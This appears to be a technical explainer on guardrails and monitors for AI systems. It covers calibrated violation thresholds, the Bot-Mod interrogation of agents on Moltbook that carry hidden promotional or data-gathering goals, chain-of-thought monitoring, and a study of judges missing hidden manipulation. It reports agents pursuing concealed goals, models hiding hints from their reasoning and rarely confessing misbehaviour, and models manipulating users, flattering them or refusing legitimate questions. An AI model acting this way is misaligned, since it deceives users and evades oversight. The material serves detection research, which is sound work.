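A yes-or-no verdict is enough to block a response, but it hides many errors. If a response violates six rules and the guardrail finds only one, the verdict "unsafe" is still correct. If the bank then wants the assistant to rewrite the response, the new version may fix that violation and keep the other five. A verdict for each rule avoids this problem and gives an employee specific findings to check. But neither kind of verdict distinguishes a clear violation from a doubtful one.

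An earlier design addressed this by grading compliance with each rule. In *SGM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) trained small filters to judge responses against 17 written specifications on subjects such as safety, diet, religion and financial advice. Several LLM judges graded each response from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and the filters learned to predict the average grade. With all the specifications together, the better filter's predictions were off by 0.36 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the best general-purpose model, which received the specifications in its prompt.

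The comparison favours the filter, because the same procedure produced the grades for training and for testing. The filter had learned to match the grades of those particular judges, which can differ from the grades people would give. An operator who adds a new rule also has to generate new examples and retrain the filter, because it can't apply rules supplied at the time of use.

Averaging grades also hides disagreement between judges. If one judge gives a response 1 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, the same as when both judges see a mild violation and give it 3. A bank might want an employee to review the disputed response but let the mild one through.

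In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check companies' statements on modern slavery against legal criteria. The model answers yes or no for each criterion. During training, an LLM judge also scores how well the model's answer and reasoning follow the rules, from 0 to 1. Because this score rates the model's response, a bank couldn't read it as the probability of a violation.

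### Separating the risk from the decision to block

Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* first outputs a token that classifies the text as "safe" or as one of 28 risks, such as "Finance". The probability of that token serves as a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the guardrail blocks a text only if the score reaches that threshold. The bank could therefore become stricter about financial advice by lowering the "Finance" threshold, without changing how the model classifies a response.

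The method uses only the most likely category, so it can miss unsafe text. Suppose the model gives "Finance" a probability of 0.36, "Property Infringement" 0.34 and "safe" 0.30. The chance that the text is unsafe is then 0.70, but with a threshold of 0.5 for each category the guardrail would pass it. Adding up the probabilities of all the categories the operator wants to block would avoid this.

Operators can also add a category or redefine an existing one in the prompt. Prediction and decision are less separate in this case, because a new definition changes both. When new rules for an online shop added prohibitions, precision was 0.99 and recall 0.84. When rules widened or narrowed existing categories, recall was 0.89 but precision only 0.65, so about a third of the flags were wrong. None of the other models in that test had higher precision. Like DynaGuard after a rule was deleted, they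 may have kept flagging content that the revised policy permits.

### A threshold from the costs of error

Let p be the probability that a response violates the policy. A wrong flag costs C_fp, a miss costs C_fn, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of flagging the response is then (1 − p)C_fp, and the expected cost of passing it is pC_fn. Flagging is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{fp} < p\,C_{fn}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

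Suppose a wrong flag costs the bank £2 in employee time, and a missed case of pressure costs an average of £18 in complaints and refunds. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 18) = 0.10. Suppose the check gives the savings answer only a 0.35 probability of pressure, because places in the fund may really be limited. Flagging the answer has an expected cost of £1.30 and passing it £6.30, so the bank should flag it even though it probably complies. If both errors cost the same, the threshold would be 0.5 and the answer would pass.

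The experiments in *YuFeng-XGuard* use thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. By this formula, 0.8 suits an operator for whom a wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss. For the bank, a miss is worse than a wrong flag, so it shouldn't simply adopt that setting.

If having the assistant try again costs £0.20 and the new answer reliably leaves out the pressure, rewriting is better than passing the original whenever p is above 0.20/18, or about 0.01.

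The formula works only if p is calibrated, so that, for example, about 35 per cent of responses with a score of 0.35 violate the policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* calls its scores calibrated, but its main results are F1 scores, which don't measure calibration because they depend only on which side of the threshold each response's score falls. A grade from 1 to 5 isn't a probability, so it can't be used directly as p.

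The bank could calibrate either kind of score by having employees label a large sample of scored responses, grouping the responses by score, and replacing each score with the share of violations in its group. The sample should come from the bank's own traffic, because violations are probably much rarer there than in a test set.

Poor calibration costs money even if the threshold is right. Suppose 15 per cent of the responses with a score of 0.08 violate the policy. The bank would pass them all at an expected cost of £2.70 each, when flagging them would cost £1.70 each.

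### One rule in two wordings

The probability of a violation also depends on how the operator words the rule. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, distinguishes rules that begin "The user must not", which take intention into account, from rules that begin "The request must not", which concern explicit content. The test consists of nine such rules and 225 requests to a technology company's AI system, and doesn't include the system's responses.

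The wording of the question to the model made a large difference. When asked whether a request complied with each rule, Llama 3.1 8B flagged every request and never identified the violated rule correctly. When it was asked instead whether the request was associated with the forbidden action, its accuracy rose from 0 to 45 per cent. The best accuracy of any model and method was still only 55 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a program that passed every request.

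The bank's policy can illustrate the difference between the two wordings, though Cisneros-Velarde doesn't give the same rule in both. The rule might be "The assistant must not press customers to buy the bank's products" when worded by purpose, and "The assistant must not mention other customers' choices or any limit on places or time" when worded by content. The table applies both versions to three answers, using invented probabilities and the threshold of 0.10.

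| Answer | Rule by purpose | Rule by content |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers have switched and places are limited | 0.35, flag | 0.99, flag |
| The fund's charges and risks, with its real closing date | 0.03, pass | 0.98, flag |
| "You'll regret leaving your money idle. Shall I open the account now?" | 0.60, flag | 0.02, pass |

The content rule is easier to apply. Its probabilities lie near 0 or 1, so the threshold hardly matters, and annotators would seldom disagree. But it blocks a closing date the customer needs and passes a plainly pushy answer. These mistakes would not show up in the usual measures, because a guardrail that enforced the rule perfectly would have an F1 of 1. The £18 would no longer be the right figure either, since many violations of the content rule do no harm.

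The purpose rule matches what the bank cares about, but it requires a judgement that people often disagree on, as the low agreement on brand bias in *DarkBench* suggests. The rules in the voice-recording conversation combine the two approaches by naming a kind of content and forbidding it when it serves a particular purpose. The bank could similarly write that the assistant must not cite scarcity or other customers' choices to hurry a purchase, except that it may state a real closing date alongside the charges and risks. That wording adds an exception, and exceptions caused the most errors for most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested at L1, so the bank would need to test the rule before relying on it.

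## Bot-Mod, which questions the author of a text to infer its purpose

A guardrail can't tell from the bank's savings answer alone whether places in the fund are really limited, and a text often doesn't reveal its author's aims either. Bot-Mod, a moderation system for AI agents, tries to infer those aims by asking the author up to three questions. Its results concern the author's purpose, which can differ from both the user intent and the response intent.

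### When two purposes produce the same message

Suppose an agent recommends a hosting service on a forum for programmers. It may have used the service and liked it, or somebody may have instructed it to promote the service. Let A be promotion, B an honest contribution and m the message. As with the requests behind a response, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(A \mid m)}{P(B \mid m)} = \frac{P(m \mid A)}{P(m \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

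If both kinds of author are equally likely to write m, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the message doesn't change the odds. If one in ten of these recommendations comes from a promoter, a classifier that flags the message will be wrong nine times in ten, and one that passes it will miss every promoter who writes it.

Usually the two kinds of author write somewhat different messages, so the text carries some evidence. If the two purposes are equally common, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach from the message alone is

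$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + d), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \big|P(m \mid A) - P(m \mid B)\big|$$

Here d is 0 if promoters and honest authors write the same messages equally often, and 1 if they never write the same message. With d = 0.4, the limit is 70 per cent. More training data can bring a classifier closer to the limit but not past it. Promoters lower the limit when they imitate honest authors.

This matters more for a rule against undisclosed advertising than for the bank's ban on pressure. The ban concerns response intent, but an advertising rule has to cover cases where two identical recommendations differ only in whether anyone ordered them.

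An answer a to a question q multiplies the odds by another factor, P(a | m, q, A) / P(a | m, q, B). The answer helps only if promoters and honest authors tend to answer differently, so questioning doesn't help detect a promoter who could answer exactly as an honest author would.

### Five intents on a network of agents

*Moltbook Moderation* (Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bot-Mod, designed for Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and comments. Moltbook opened in January 2026, and Meta announced in March that it was buying the site. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by then, although two independent studies found significantly fewer active ones.

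An ordinary content filter first removes posts with open advertising or abuse. Bot-Mod handles the posts that pass and assigns each author one of five intents.

| Intent | What the agent wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | To take part in the discussion, with no outside goal | Explaining how to set up a program |
| Elicitation | To get others to reveal sensitive details | Asking programmers to share the settings of their build systems |
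| Narrative pushing | To move people towards a position while seeming to have no agenda | Shifting a community's preference towards one cryptocurrency exchange |
| Subtle promotion | To steer people to a product while sounding neutral | Presenting the agent's own exchange as the new trend |
| Spam | To post irrelevant material repeatedly | Bragging about trading profits again and again |

Only organic contribution counts as benign. Al-Lawati and colleagues drew up the list by having GPT-5-mini group the posting histories of Moltbook users by apparent purpose. Human annotators then reduced the groups to these five intents. The boundaries between intents aren't always sharp. The examples of narrative pushing and subtle promotion both involve favouring a cryptocurrency exchange, and a reader would have to know who owned it to tell them apart.

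### The prior from the message

The moderator in the main experiments is Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. It reads the message and the name of the community, and Bot-Mod records the probability p(t) that it gives to each intent label t. The prior, which is the estimate before any questions, is

$$P_0(t) = 0.9\,\frac{p(t)^{1/T}}{\sum_s p(s)^{1/T}} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{5}$$

The constant T makes the probabilities less extreme. The second term gives every intent a prior of at least 0.02, so later evidence can still raise the probability of an intent the model had ruled out.

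Al-Lawati and colleagues chose the T that maximized the probability of the true intents in the training data, which was 7.86. This value reduces a 99-to-1 ratio between the probabilities of two labels to about 1.8 to 1. The model was therefore far too confident about purposes it had inferred from the message alone.

### Three questions and how Bot-Mod scores the answers

The questions use three techniques from research on interviewing people, in this order:

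1. A question about process that the agent is unlikely to expect, such as how it chose where to post and what it did next.
2. A request for specifics that someone could check, such as the exact links the agent has shared and the threads where it shared them.
3. A claim that the agent serves a goal outside the conversation, with an invitation to correct it. This is the Scharff technique, named after a German interrogator in the Second World War who preferred to appear to know the answer already.

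Each technique has four versions, and Bot-Mod picks one at random so that an agent can't prepare for a particular question. The agent answers in up to 200 tokens, with its hidden instructions and earlier answers in its context.

Bot-Mod computes how probable each of these answers would be under each of five intents, rather than having an LLM judge decide whether the answers sound honest. For each intent, the moderator model receives a prompt that contains the original message and the question, and casts the model as an agent with a matching goal, such as promoting a product while sounding neutral. Bot-Mod then adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the agent's actual answer. The goal descriptions all have the same form so that differences in format don't affect the scores.

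The backtranslation defence used a similar calculation to test whether a guessed request could explain a response. Bot-Mod compares five explanations and carries the result forward from one question to the next. If answer k has n tokens and a total log-probability of ℓ(t) under intent t, then

$$s_k(t) = \frac{\ell_k(t)}{n_k} - \mu_q(t), \qquad P_k(t) \propto P_{k-1}(t)\, e^{\beta s_k(t)}$$

The correction μ is the average score per token that training answers to the same kind of question get under intent t. It is needed because some role descriptions make almost any answer look more probable. Suppose an answer scores −1.22 per token under organic contribution and −1.25 under subtle promotion, so that organic contribution fits slightly better. If μ is −1.20 for organic contribution and −1.30 for subtle promotion, subtracting it gives corrected scores of −0.02 and +0.05. The answer is therefore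 a little less probable than usual for an honest agent and a little more probable than usual for a promoter.

Now let the prior be 0.7 for organic contribution and 0.3 for subtle promotion, leaving out the other three intents. The weight β is 15.4, which Al-Lawati and colleagues also fitted on the training data. The update gives

$$P_1(\text{promotion}) = \frac{0.3\,e^{15.4 \times 0.05}}{0.3\,e^{15.4 \times 0.05} + 0.7\,e^{15.4 \times (-0.02)}} = \frac{0.648}{0.648 + 0.514} \approx 0.56$$

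A single answer has made promotion the more probable intent by a small margin. If the moderator model modeled the agents perfectly, the right weight would be the number of tokens in the answer. For a 150-token answer, the same difference in scores would then multiply the odds by about 36,000, compared with about 2.9 at a weight of 15.4. The low weight makes sense because the moderator model only approximates how a promoter would answer.

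Bot-Mod stops when one intent reaches a probability of 0.98, or after three questions, and reports the most probable intent. In the example, two more answers with the same scores would raise the probability of promotion to 0.79 and then 0.92, so Bot-Mod would ask all three questions and finish below the threshold. Only 21 to 22 per cent of cases reached 0.98 within three questions, and 8 to 10 per cent stopped early.

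The calculation treats each answer as separate evidence, because the prompt for scoring an answer leaves out the earlier ones. But the agent does see its earlier answers. If it tells a misleading story and repeats it twice, Bot-Mod may count it three times.

### What the questions added

To test Bot-Mod, Al-Lawati and colleagues generated agents with hidden instructions that matched the five intents and had them write posts and comments. The true label is the purpose stated in an agent's instructions, so no reader had to judge it from the text. Some tests used Moltbook communities that appeared in the training data, and others used new ones.

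The main measure combines two F1 scores:

$$F1_{val} = F1_y^{0.7} \times F1_t^{0.3}$$

F1_y, the binary F1, measures how well a method separates malicious agents from benign ones. F1_t measures how well it identifies the type of malice among the malicious agents it catches. Asking questions raised Bot-Mod's composite score from 0.610 to 0.736 on familiar communities and from 0.604 to 0.684 on new ones. The gains were largest on comments, which are short and give the moderator less information than posts.

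The table compares Bot-Mod with three methods that use the same moderator model. AgentXposed is an earlier interrogation method that scores an agent on six personality traits and flags it if the scores shift during questioning.

| Method | Composite, familiar | Composite, new | False positive rate, familiar | False positive rate, new | Recall, familiar | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
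| Direct answer from the message | 0.601 | 0.600 | 5.5% | 9.2% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Written reasoning about the message | 0.508 | 0.541 | 6.1% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| AgentXposed | 0.499 | 0.491 | 23.9% | 25.4% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 0.684 | 9.1% | 7.0% | 67.2% | 58.3% |

Written reasoning about the message lowered the score, which is less surprising if the message doesn't contain the answer. AgentXposed questioned the agents but still did worse than a direct answer, so questioning helps only if the method can identify which answers are revealing.

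On familiar communities, Bot-Mod caught more malicious agents than a direct answer did but also wrongly flagged more honest ones, so part of its higher recall could come from a lower threshold for flagging. Al-Lawati and colleagues checked this by adjusting Bot-Mod's threshold until its false positive rate equalled that of the direct answer. Bot-Mod's recall was then 60 per cent on familiar communities and 66 per cent on new ones, compared with 50 and 54 per cent for the direct answer.

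Spam agents were the easiest to identify, mainly from their answers about process and to the Scharff claim. Other methods often flagged these agents but almost never identified them as spam. Elicitation was the hardest intent to detect. Answers revealed little about it on familiar communities and were slightly misleading on new ones. This may be because an agent that collects passwords or settings can describe its routine as easily as a curious programmer can, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The request for checkable specifics was the weakest of the three techniques. Bot-Mod judges only an answer's wording, so it would miss a false link that a moderator could expose by opening it.

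### Likelihoods or an LLM judge

Al-Lawati and colleagues also had an LLM judge name the intent from the questions and answers. Its composite score was 0.655 on familiar communities and 0.661 on new ones. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from asking questions, and that the likelihood calculation adds to it on familiar communities. The composite scores fit that conclusion on new communities, where the judge got more than two-thirds of the improvement from the same answers. On familiar communities it got only about a third, so the likelihoods seem to have contributed more than the questions there. Part of the difference may be because Bot-Mod's constants were fitted on data from the familiar communities.

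On new communities, Bot-Mod's composite score was higher by only 0.023, which is within the noise, and the judge had the higher binary F1. Given the composite scores, the judge's F1 for naming the kind of malice must have been below about 0.58, compared with 0.65 for Bot-Mod. The judge also raised more false alarms. Which method is better therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which is greater if a flag removes a post than if it only sends the post to a human moderator.

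Other models given the same answers also wrongly flagged more honest agents. Adding the questions and answers to the input of the model that gave a direct answer raised its false positive rate from 5.5 to 15.8 per cent on familiar communities and from 9.2 to 18.2 per cent on new ones. A version that criticised and revised its own first answer wrongly flagged about 70 per cent of the honest agents. One likely reason is that every transcript contains the Scharff claim, an accusation that the agent has a hidden goal, and usually a denial. Bot-Mod's correction for typical answers should remove much of this effect, because honest agents deny the accusation too.

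Bot-Mod can lose this advantage with a different moderator model. Replacing Qwen3-8B with Mistral-7B raised its composite score slightly, to 0.738 on familiar communities and 0.712 on new ones, but it then wrongly flagged 35 and 40 per cent of honest agents respectively. With Llama-3.1-8B it wrongly flagged about a quarter. An operator who chose a moderator model by composite score alone would pick Mistral-7B despite these errors.

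Even Qwen3-8B's false positive rate could be too high for a real network. The reported precision implies that slightly over 40 per cent of the test cases were malicious. If the share on a real network were 5 per cent, and Bot-Mod performed as it did on familiar communities, it would flag about 34 of the 50 malicious authors in every 1,000 and 86 of the 950 honest ones, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

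### Cost and confidence

Bot-Mod needs about 18 calls to the moderator model per case, largely because it scores each answer under five intents. Lowering the stopping threshold from 0.98 to 0.90 reduces the average number of questions from about 2.9 to 1.8. The binary F1 and the false positive rate hardly change, although Bot-Mod gets worse at identifying the kind of malice, so a third question is seldom worth asking if an operator only needs to know whether an author is malicious. With a threshold of 0.85, Bot-Mod asks about one question on average and still keeps roughly 70 per cent of the improvement in the composite score.

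Bot-Mod's probabilities are too high. When it stopped because an intent had reached a probability of 0.98, it correctly classified the intent as malicious or benign 93 per cent of the time. If the probabilities were calibrated, that figure should have been at least 98 per cent, because choosing between malicious and benign is easier than naming the exact intent. For cases that never reached the threshold, accuracy was 77 per cent on familiar communities and 73 per cent on new ones. An operator could still use the threshold to sort cases, acting on the fifth that reach it and sending the rest to a person.

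### Personas, models and the closed list

The tests used synthetic agents. Each had a purpose written into its instructions, and an LLM judge had confirmed that the instructions matched the intended label. Agents on Moltbook may have several purposes or change them. According to TechRadar, CNBC found that people appeared to direct individual posts on the site, and a security flaw, since fixed, let anyone post as any agent. In either case, the agent that answers the moderator may have no information about why the post was written.

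The agents also ran on small models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). A more capable model might keep its cover story consistent through three questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues leave such agents to future work, along with agents whose bad aims come from training. In an earlier version of Bot-Mod, the moderator model wrote its own questions and interpreted the answers directly. Instructing malicious agents to feign innocence made little difference to that version's overall score.

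Bot-Mod has to fit every author into one of five intents, four of them malicious. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook. Several classes can serve the same intent, but the four malicious intents are unlikely to cover them all. A poor fit may not show in the result, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose an answer's corrected scores are −0.60 under organic contribution and −0.50 under subtle promotion. Both intents explain the answer badly, yet it multiplies the odds of promotion by 4.7. Bot-Mod could also set a minimum score for the best intent and send cases that fall below it to a person.

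Another limitation is that Bot-Mod's verdict is about the author, so an operator whose written policy governs texts would still have to check the text. An agent instructed to promote a product may write a useful post that breaks no rule, and the test still counts it as malicious. The labels also don't cover agents with honest instructions that cause harm by accident.

The bank could ask its own assistant similar questions, but it would probably learn less. It can already read the assistant's instructions, and if the pressure came from training instead, the assistant's explanation for mentioning other customers could be plausible without being accurate. To find out whether places in the fund are really limited, the bank would do better to ask the people who run the fund.

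A company that runs a model can sometimes read its chain of thought, which may reveal a purpose that the response conceals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that models can use this text to work out their answers, so it may contain intentions that training discourages them from showing in the answers. But the text is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, along with evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning often acknowledged a misleading hint that the answer left out, though in some cases neither mentioned it. This evidence may also be getting weaker, since Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency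 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all described growing difficulty in monitoring the reasoning of their newest models. Inviting a model to confess is a poor substitute. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models given the option of reporting their own misbehaviour did so in only about 16 per cent of the cases that called for it. If the bank's assistant wrote in its reasoning that it should hurry the customer, that would be strong evidence of pressure, but reasoning that never mentioned hurry would be only weak evidence that the answer applied none.

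## The hidden intentions study of how often judges miss a disguised purpose

An operator often has to check a response using only its text and the prompt. Srivastav and colleagues, at the German security research centre CISPA, measured how well classifiers and LLM judges detect hidden intentions in responses under those conditions. The two best judges missed 7 and 12 per cent when told which hidden intention to look for. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed 22 per cent when told and 52 per cent when not told.

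### Ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues drew ten categories from research on persuasion and influence. In a small preliminary study, they looked for each category in three publicly available models and found examples of all ten.

| Category | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges to avoid a clear position | Qwen 4B reports only that "some studies" disagree on whether capital punishment deters crime |
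| Authority bias | Claims expertise it lacks | Aya 8B gives advice "as a licensed pharmacist" |
| Safetyism (excessive caution) | Refuses or dodges a legitimate question | Llama 3.1 8B won't discuss weaknesses in two-factor authentication |
| Simulated consensus | Invents agreement | Qwen 4B cites unnamed "established dieticians" in favour of organic food |
| Unsafe coding | Supplies insecure code | Mistral Small 3.1 encrypts messages by an outdated method |
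| Commercial manipulation | Steers the user to a product covertly | A small DeepSeek model writes "Cheapskate Chevrolet" and prefers Dongfeng |
| Political manipulation | Favours one ideology | Falcon 7B gives only the arguments for labour unions |
| Selective personalisation | Agrees with users to please them | Hermes 3 8B tells a user who dismisses therapy "you're absolutely right" |
| Emotional manipulation | Works on guilt, fear or attachment | Grok 3 shames a user for ordering a large pizza |
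| Disinformation | States falsehoods confidently | Vicuna 7B explains why tall people from Nevada should avoid the keto diet |

The examples show that such responses occur, but not how often. Apart from Grok 3, the 23 models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters. Some prompts also invited the behaviour. The user addressed Aya as a licensed pharmacist and asked Vicuna why, not whether, tall Nevadans should avoid the diet. The answer on capital punishment may be an accurate summary of disputed research.

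### A test set with known labels

For the main experiment, Srivastav and colleagues instructed ordinary models to show each hidden intention on one topic and to answer normally otherwise. In one scenario, the model promoted Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars. The test set has about 4,000 prompt-response pairs, roughly 400 for each category, and about half of the responses have a hidden intention. As with Bot-Mod's synthetic agents, the labels come from the instructions rather than a reader's judgement.

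To audit these labels, three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the study, labelled a tenth of the responses without seeing the original labels. Their majority label matched the original for 95 per cent of the sample. The match rate was lowest for excessive caution and unsafe coding, at 87.5 per cent each. Agreement among the three researchers, measured by a version of kappa for several annotators, ranged from 0.47 for unsafe coding to 0.97 for simulated consensus.

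Labels of this kind contain some errors because models don't always follow instructions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot had a script specifying when to manipulate the user. Human coders found the intended manipulation in 88 per cent of the turns where the script called for it, and some manipulation in 2 per cent of the turns that were supposed to be neutral. *AI Watchdog* therefore treats a classifier's departures from the script as disagreements, not as definite errors. The error rates below call for the same caution, especially those of only a few per cent.

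### Classifiers that learned the topic

Srivastav and colleagues first trained a separate embedding classifier for each category. They then tested each classifier on a second topic to see whether it had learned the behaviour or only the first topic. For excessive caution, the first topic was pizza and the second was plants.

The classifiers were very accurate on new examples from the first topic, but they often flagged normal answers on the second topic, plants. Adding normal answers about plants to the training data fixed this, but the classifiers then missed most of the evasive answers about plants. They did moderately well on a few categories in this last test, mainly because the responses in those categories shared a distinctive style.

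The last test is harsh because plants appeared only in normal answers during training, so the rule "answers about plants are fine" was correct for every training example. Training on some violations from several topics would probably produce a better classifier.

Research on covert advertising supports a less pessimistic view. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors on 44,727 responses, about a third of which contained an inserted advertisement. They then rewrote the test advertisements in other styles, such as covert instead of overt or emotional instead of factual, and changed the model that wrote them. Simple classifiers that could run on a phone performed poorly after these changes, but models trained to mark the exact words of the advertisement were largely robust.

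An advertisement usually points to a product that such a detector can look for. The bank's policy, however, lets the assistant describe the fund, so a detector that marks every favourable mention of it would also mark many answers that comply.

### LLM judges under three conditions

The LLM judges read the prompt and the response and returned a yes or no. In the first condition, the judge had a description of the specific category to look for. In the second, it had short definitions of all ten categories and checked whether any applied. In the third, it had only general advice on spotting hidden influence. The percentages are averages over the ten categories.

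| Judge | Missed, category named | Missed, ten definitions | Missed, told nothing | Wrongly flagged, category named | Wrongly flagged, ten definitions | Wrongly flagged, told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 9% | 20% | 10% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 27% | 11% | 21% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 33% | 52% | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | not tested | 2% | 15% | not tested | 66% |

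When the judges were not given a named category, o3 flagged few responses and missed half of the hidden intentions. Claude Opus 4 missed almost none, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 94 per cent of the clean responses in the political category.

The F1 scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and o3 fell from the first condition to the second and again to the third. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that the ten definitions help, though less than naming the category. But the definitions seem mainly to have made the two GPT models more likely to flag any response, whether or not it had a hidden intention. GPT-4.1 flagged hidden intentions 62 percentage points more often than clean responses with the definitions, and 61 points more often without them. For GPT-5.4, the differences were 61 and 63 points. The extra flags raise F1 because half of the test responses have a hidden intention.

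An operator could instead ask about each category in turn, but the false alarms would accumulate. If ten questions each had a false positive rate of 10 per cent and the errors were independent, 65 per cent of clean responses would get at least one flag.

The results vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. When the category was named, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and o3 judged every response in the simulated consensus category correctly. That accuracy may not carry over to the bank's savings answer, which appeals to what other customers have done, because the consensus in the test was always invented and many of the bank's customers may really have switched.

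Commercial manipulation was much harder to detect. With the category named, GPT-4.1 missed 32 per cent of the cases, GPT-5.4 missed 51 per cent and o3 missed 64 per cent. All three missed fewer when they checked for hidden influence in general. GPT-4.1 then missed only 3.5 per cent, but it wrongly flagged 32 per cent of clean responses, up from 13 per cent. A judge may accept the recommendation of one brand as ordinary advice when checking for commercial manipulation, but flag every one-sided answer when checking for any hidden influence.

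Without a named category, the judges almost never detected strategic vagueness. GPT-4.1 missed 96 per cent of it, GPT-5.4 more than 99 per cent and o3 all of it, although the general advice listed vague and overly cautious phrasing among the signs. One vague response said that exercise may help maintain healthy blood pressure, that people differ, and that it is best to consult a doctor first. Many readers would take that for normal medical caution.

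Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one such model, QwQ-32B, and found that it often rationalized manipulative responses as harmless. The other models also wrote an analysis before their verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show whether written reasoning helps.

GPT-5.4 is the newest judge in the study. Srivastav and colleagues did not test any Gemini models as judges, or more recent models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Opus 5.5. No one seems to have replicated the study with newer judges.

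### From error rates to precision

In the test set, about half of the responses had a hidden intention. On a real service the share is probably much lower, which changes the meaning of a flag. Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N responses, πN violate the policy and the check flags rπN of those. The other (1 − π)N comply, and the check flags f(1 − π)N of them. Precision is then

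$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses and 1 per cent of them violate the policy. When the category is named, GPT-4.1 has a recall of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.10. It would find 880 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flag 9,900 of the 99,000 compliant responses. Only 880 of its 10,780 flags would be correct, a precision of about 8 per cent.

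For half of the flags to be right, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives

$$f = \frac{r\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.88 \times 0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.009$$

GPT-4.1 would therefore need a false positive rate of about 0.9 per cent, less than a tenth of its actual rate. It would need a rate of about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

The study doesn't measure how common hidden intentions are, and other research suggests that their prevalence varies widely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates that 0.076 per cent of real conversations with a chatbot have a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This harm isn't one of the ten categories, and the figure counts conversations rather than single responses, but it shows how rare a serious problem can be. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that when users said goodbye to five companion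 apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative, such as complaints that the user was leaving too soon. A sixth app produced no manipulative replies. The table applies GPT-4.1's average error rates to both figures and to three round numbers.

| Prevalence | Violations in 100,000 responses | Found | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076% | 76 | 67 | 9,992 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 880 | 9,900 | 8% |
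| 10% | 10,000 | 8,800 | 9,000 | 49% |
| 37.4% | 37,400 | 32,912 | 6,260 | 84% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 44,000 | 5,000 | 90% |

The same judge could thus be quite useful to someone auditing companion apps and close to useless for finding a very rare problem.

Low prevalence also changes which judge looks best. When no category is named, o3 has the lowest F1 of the judges because it misses so many violations. But at a prevalence of 1 per cent, it would find 480 violations and raise 2,970 false alarms, a precision of about 14 per cent. Under the same conditions, precision would be only 4 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

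The test set is too small to show that a judge has reached the necessary false positive rate in any one category. Each category has only about 200 clean responses. When GPT-4.1 flags none of them, as with simulated consensus, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At 1 per cent prevalence, precision could then be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. If 2 per cent of the responses labelled clean contained some manipulation, as in *AI Watchdog*, even a perfect judge would appear to have a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

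### Whether detection is fundamentally difficult

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that detection is fundamentally difficult when violations are rare and auditors don't know what to look for, which makes legal bans on manipulative systems, such as the EU's, hard to enforce. They regard their results as a best case for detection, because the hidden intentions they tested were expressed overtly. In the Mercedes scenario, for example, the model promotes the brand in every answer about cars. A model that favoured the brand slightly, and only when a user seemed undecided, would be harder to catch.

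The test also consists of single exchanges. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which studies relationships with AI companions, argues that one message reveals only part of a problem in such a relationship, so a judge needs the surrounding conversation. Similarly, the bank's assistant would be pressuring a customer if it mentioned the fund ten times in one conversation, even though each answer could be acceptable on its own.

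In other respects, real traffic may be easier than the test, because many conversations give a judge little reason to suspect anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90,000 of the bank's 100,000 responses concern balances and opening hours, and that the judge wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of those. The other 10,000 are answers about savings and include all 1,000 violations. On these, the judge has GPT-4.1's average error rates. It would raise 90 false alarms on the routine responses and 900 on the savings answers, and would find 880 violations. Precision would be 47 per cent instead of 8, with overall prevalence still at 1 per cent. The false positive rate depends on the mixture of responses, so an operator has to measure it on its own traffic.

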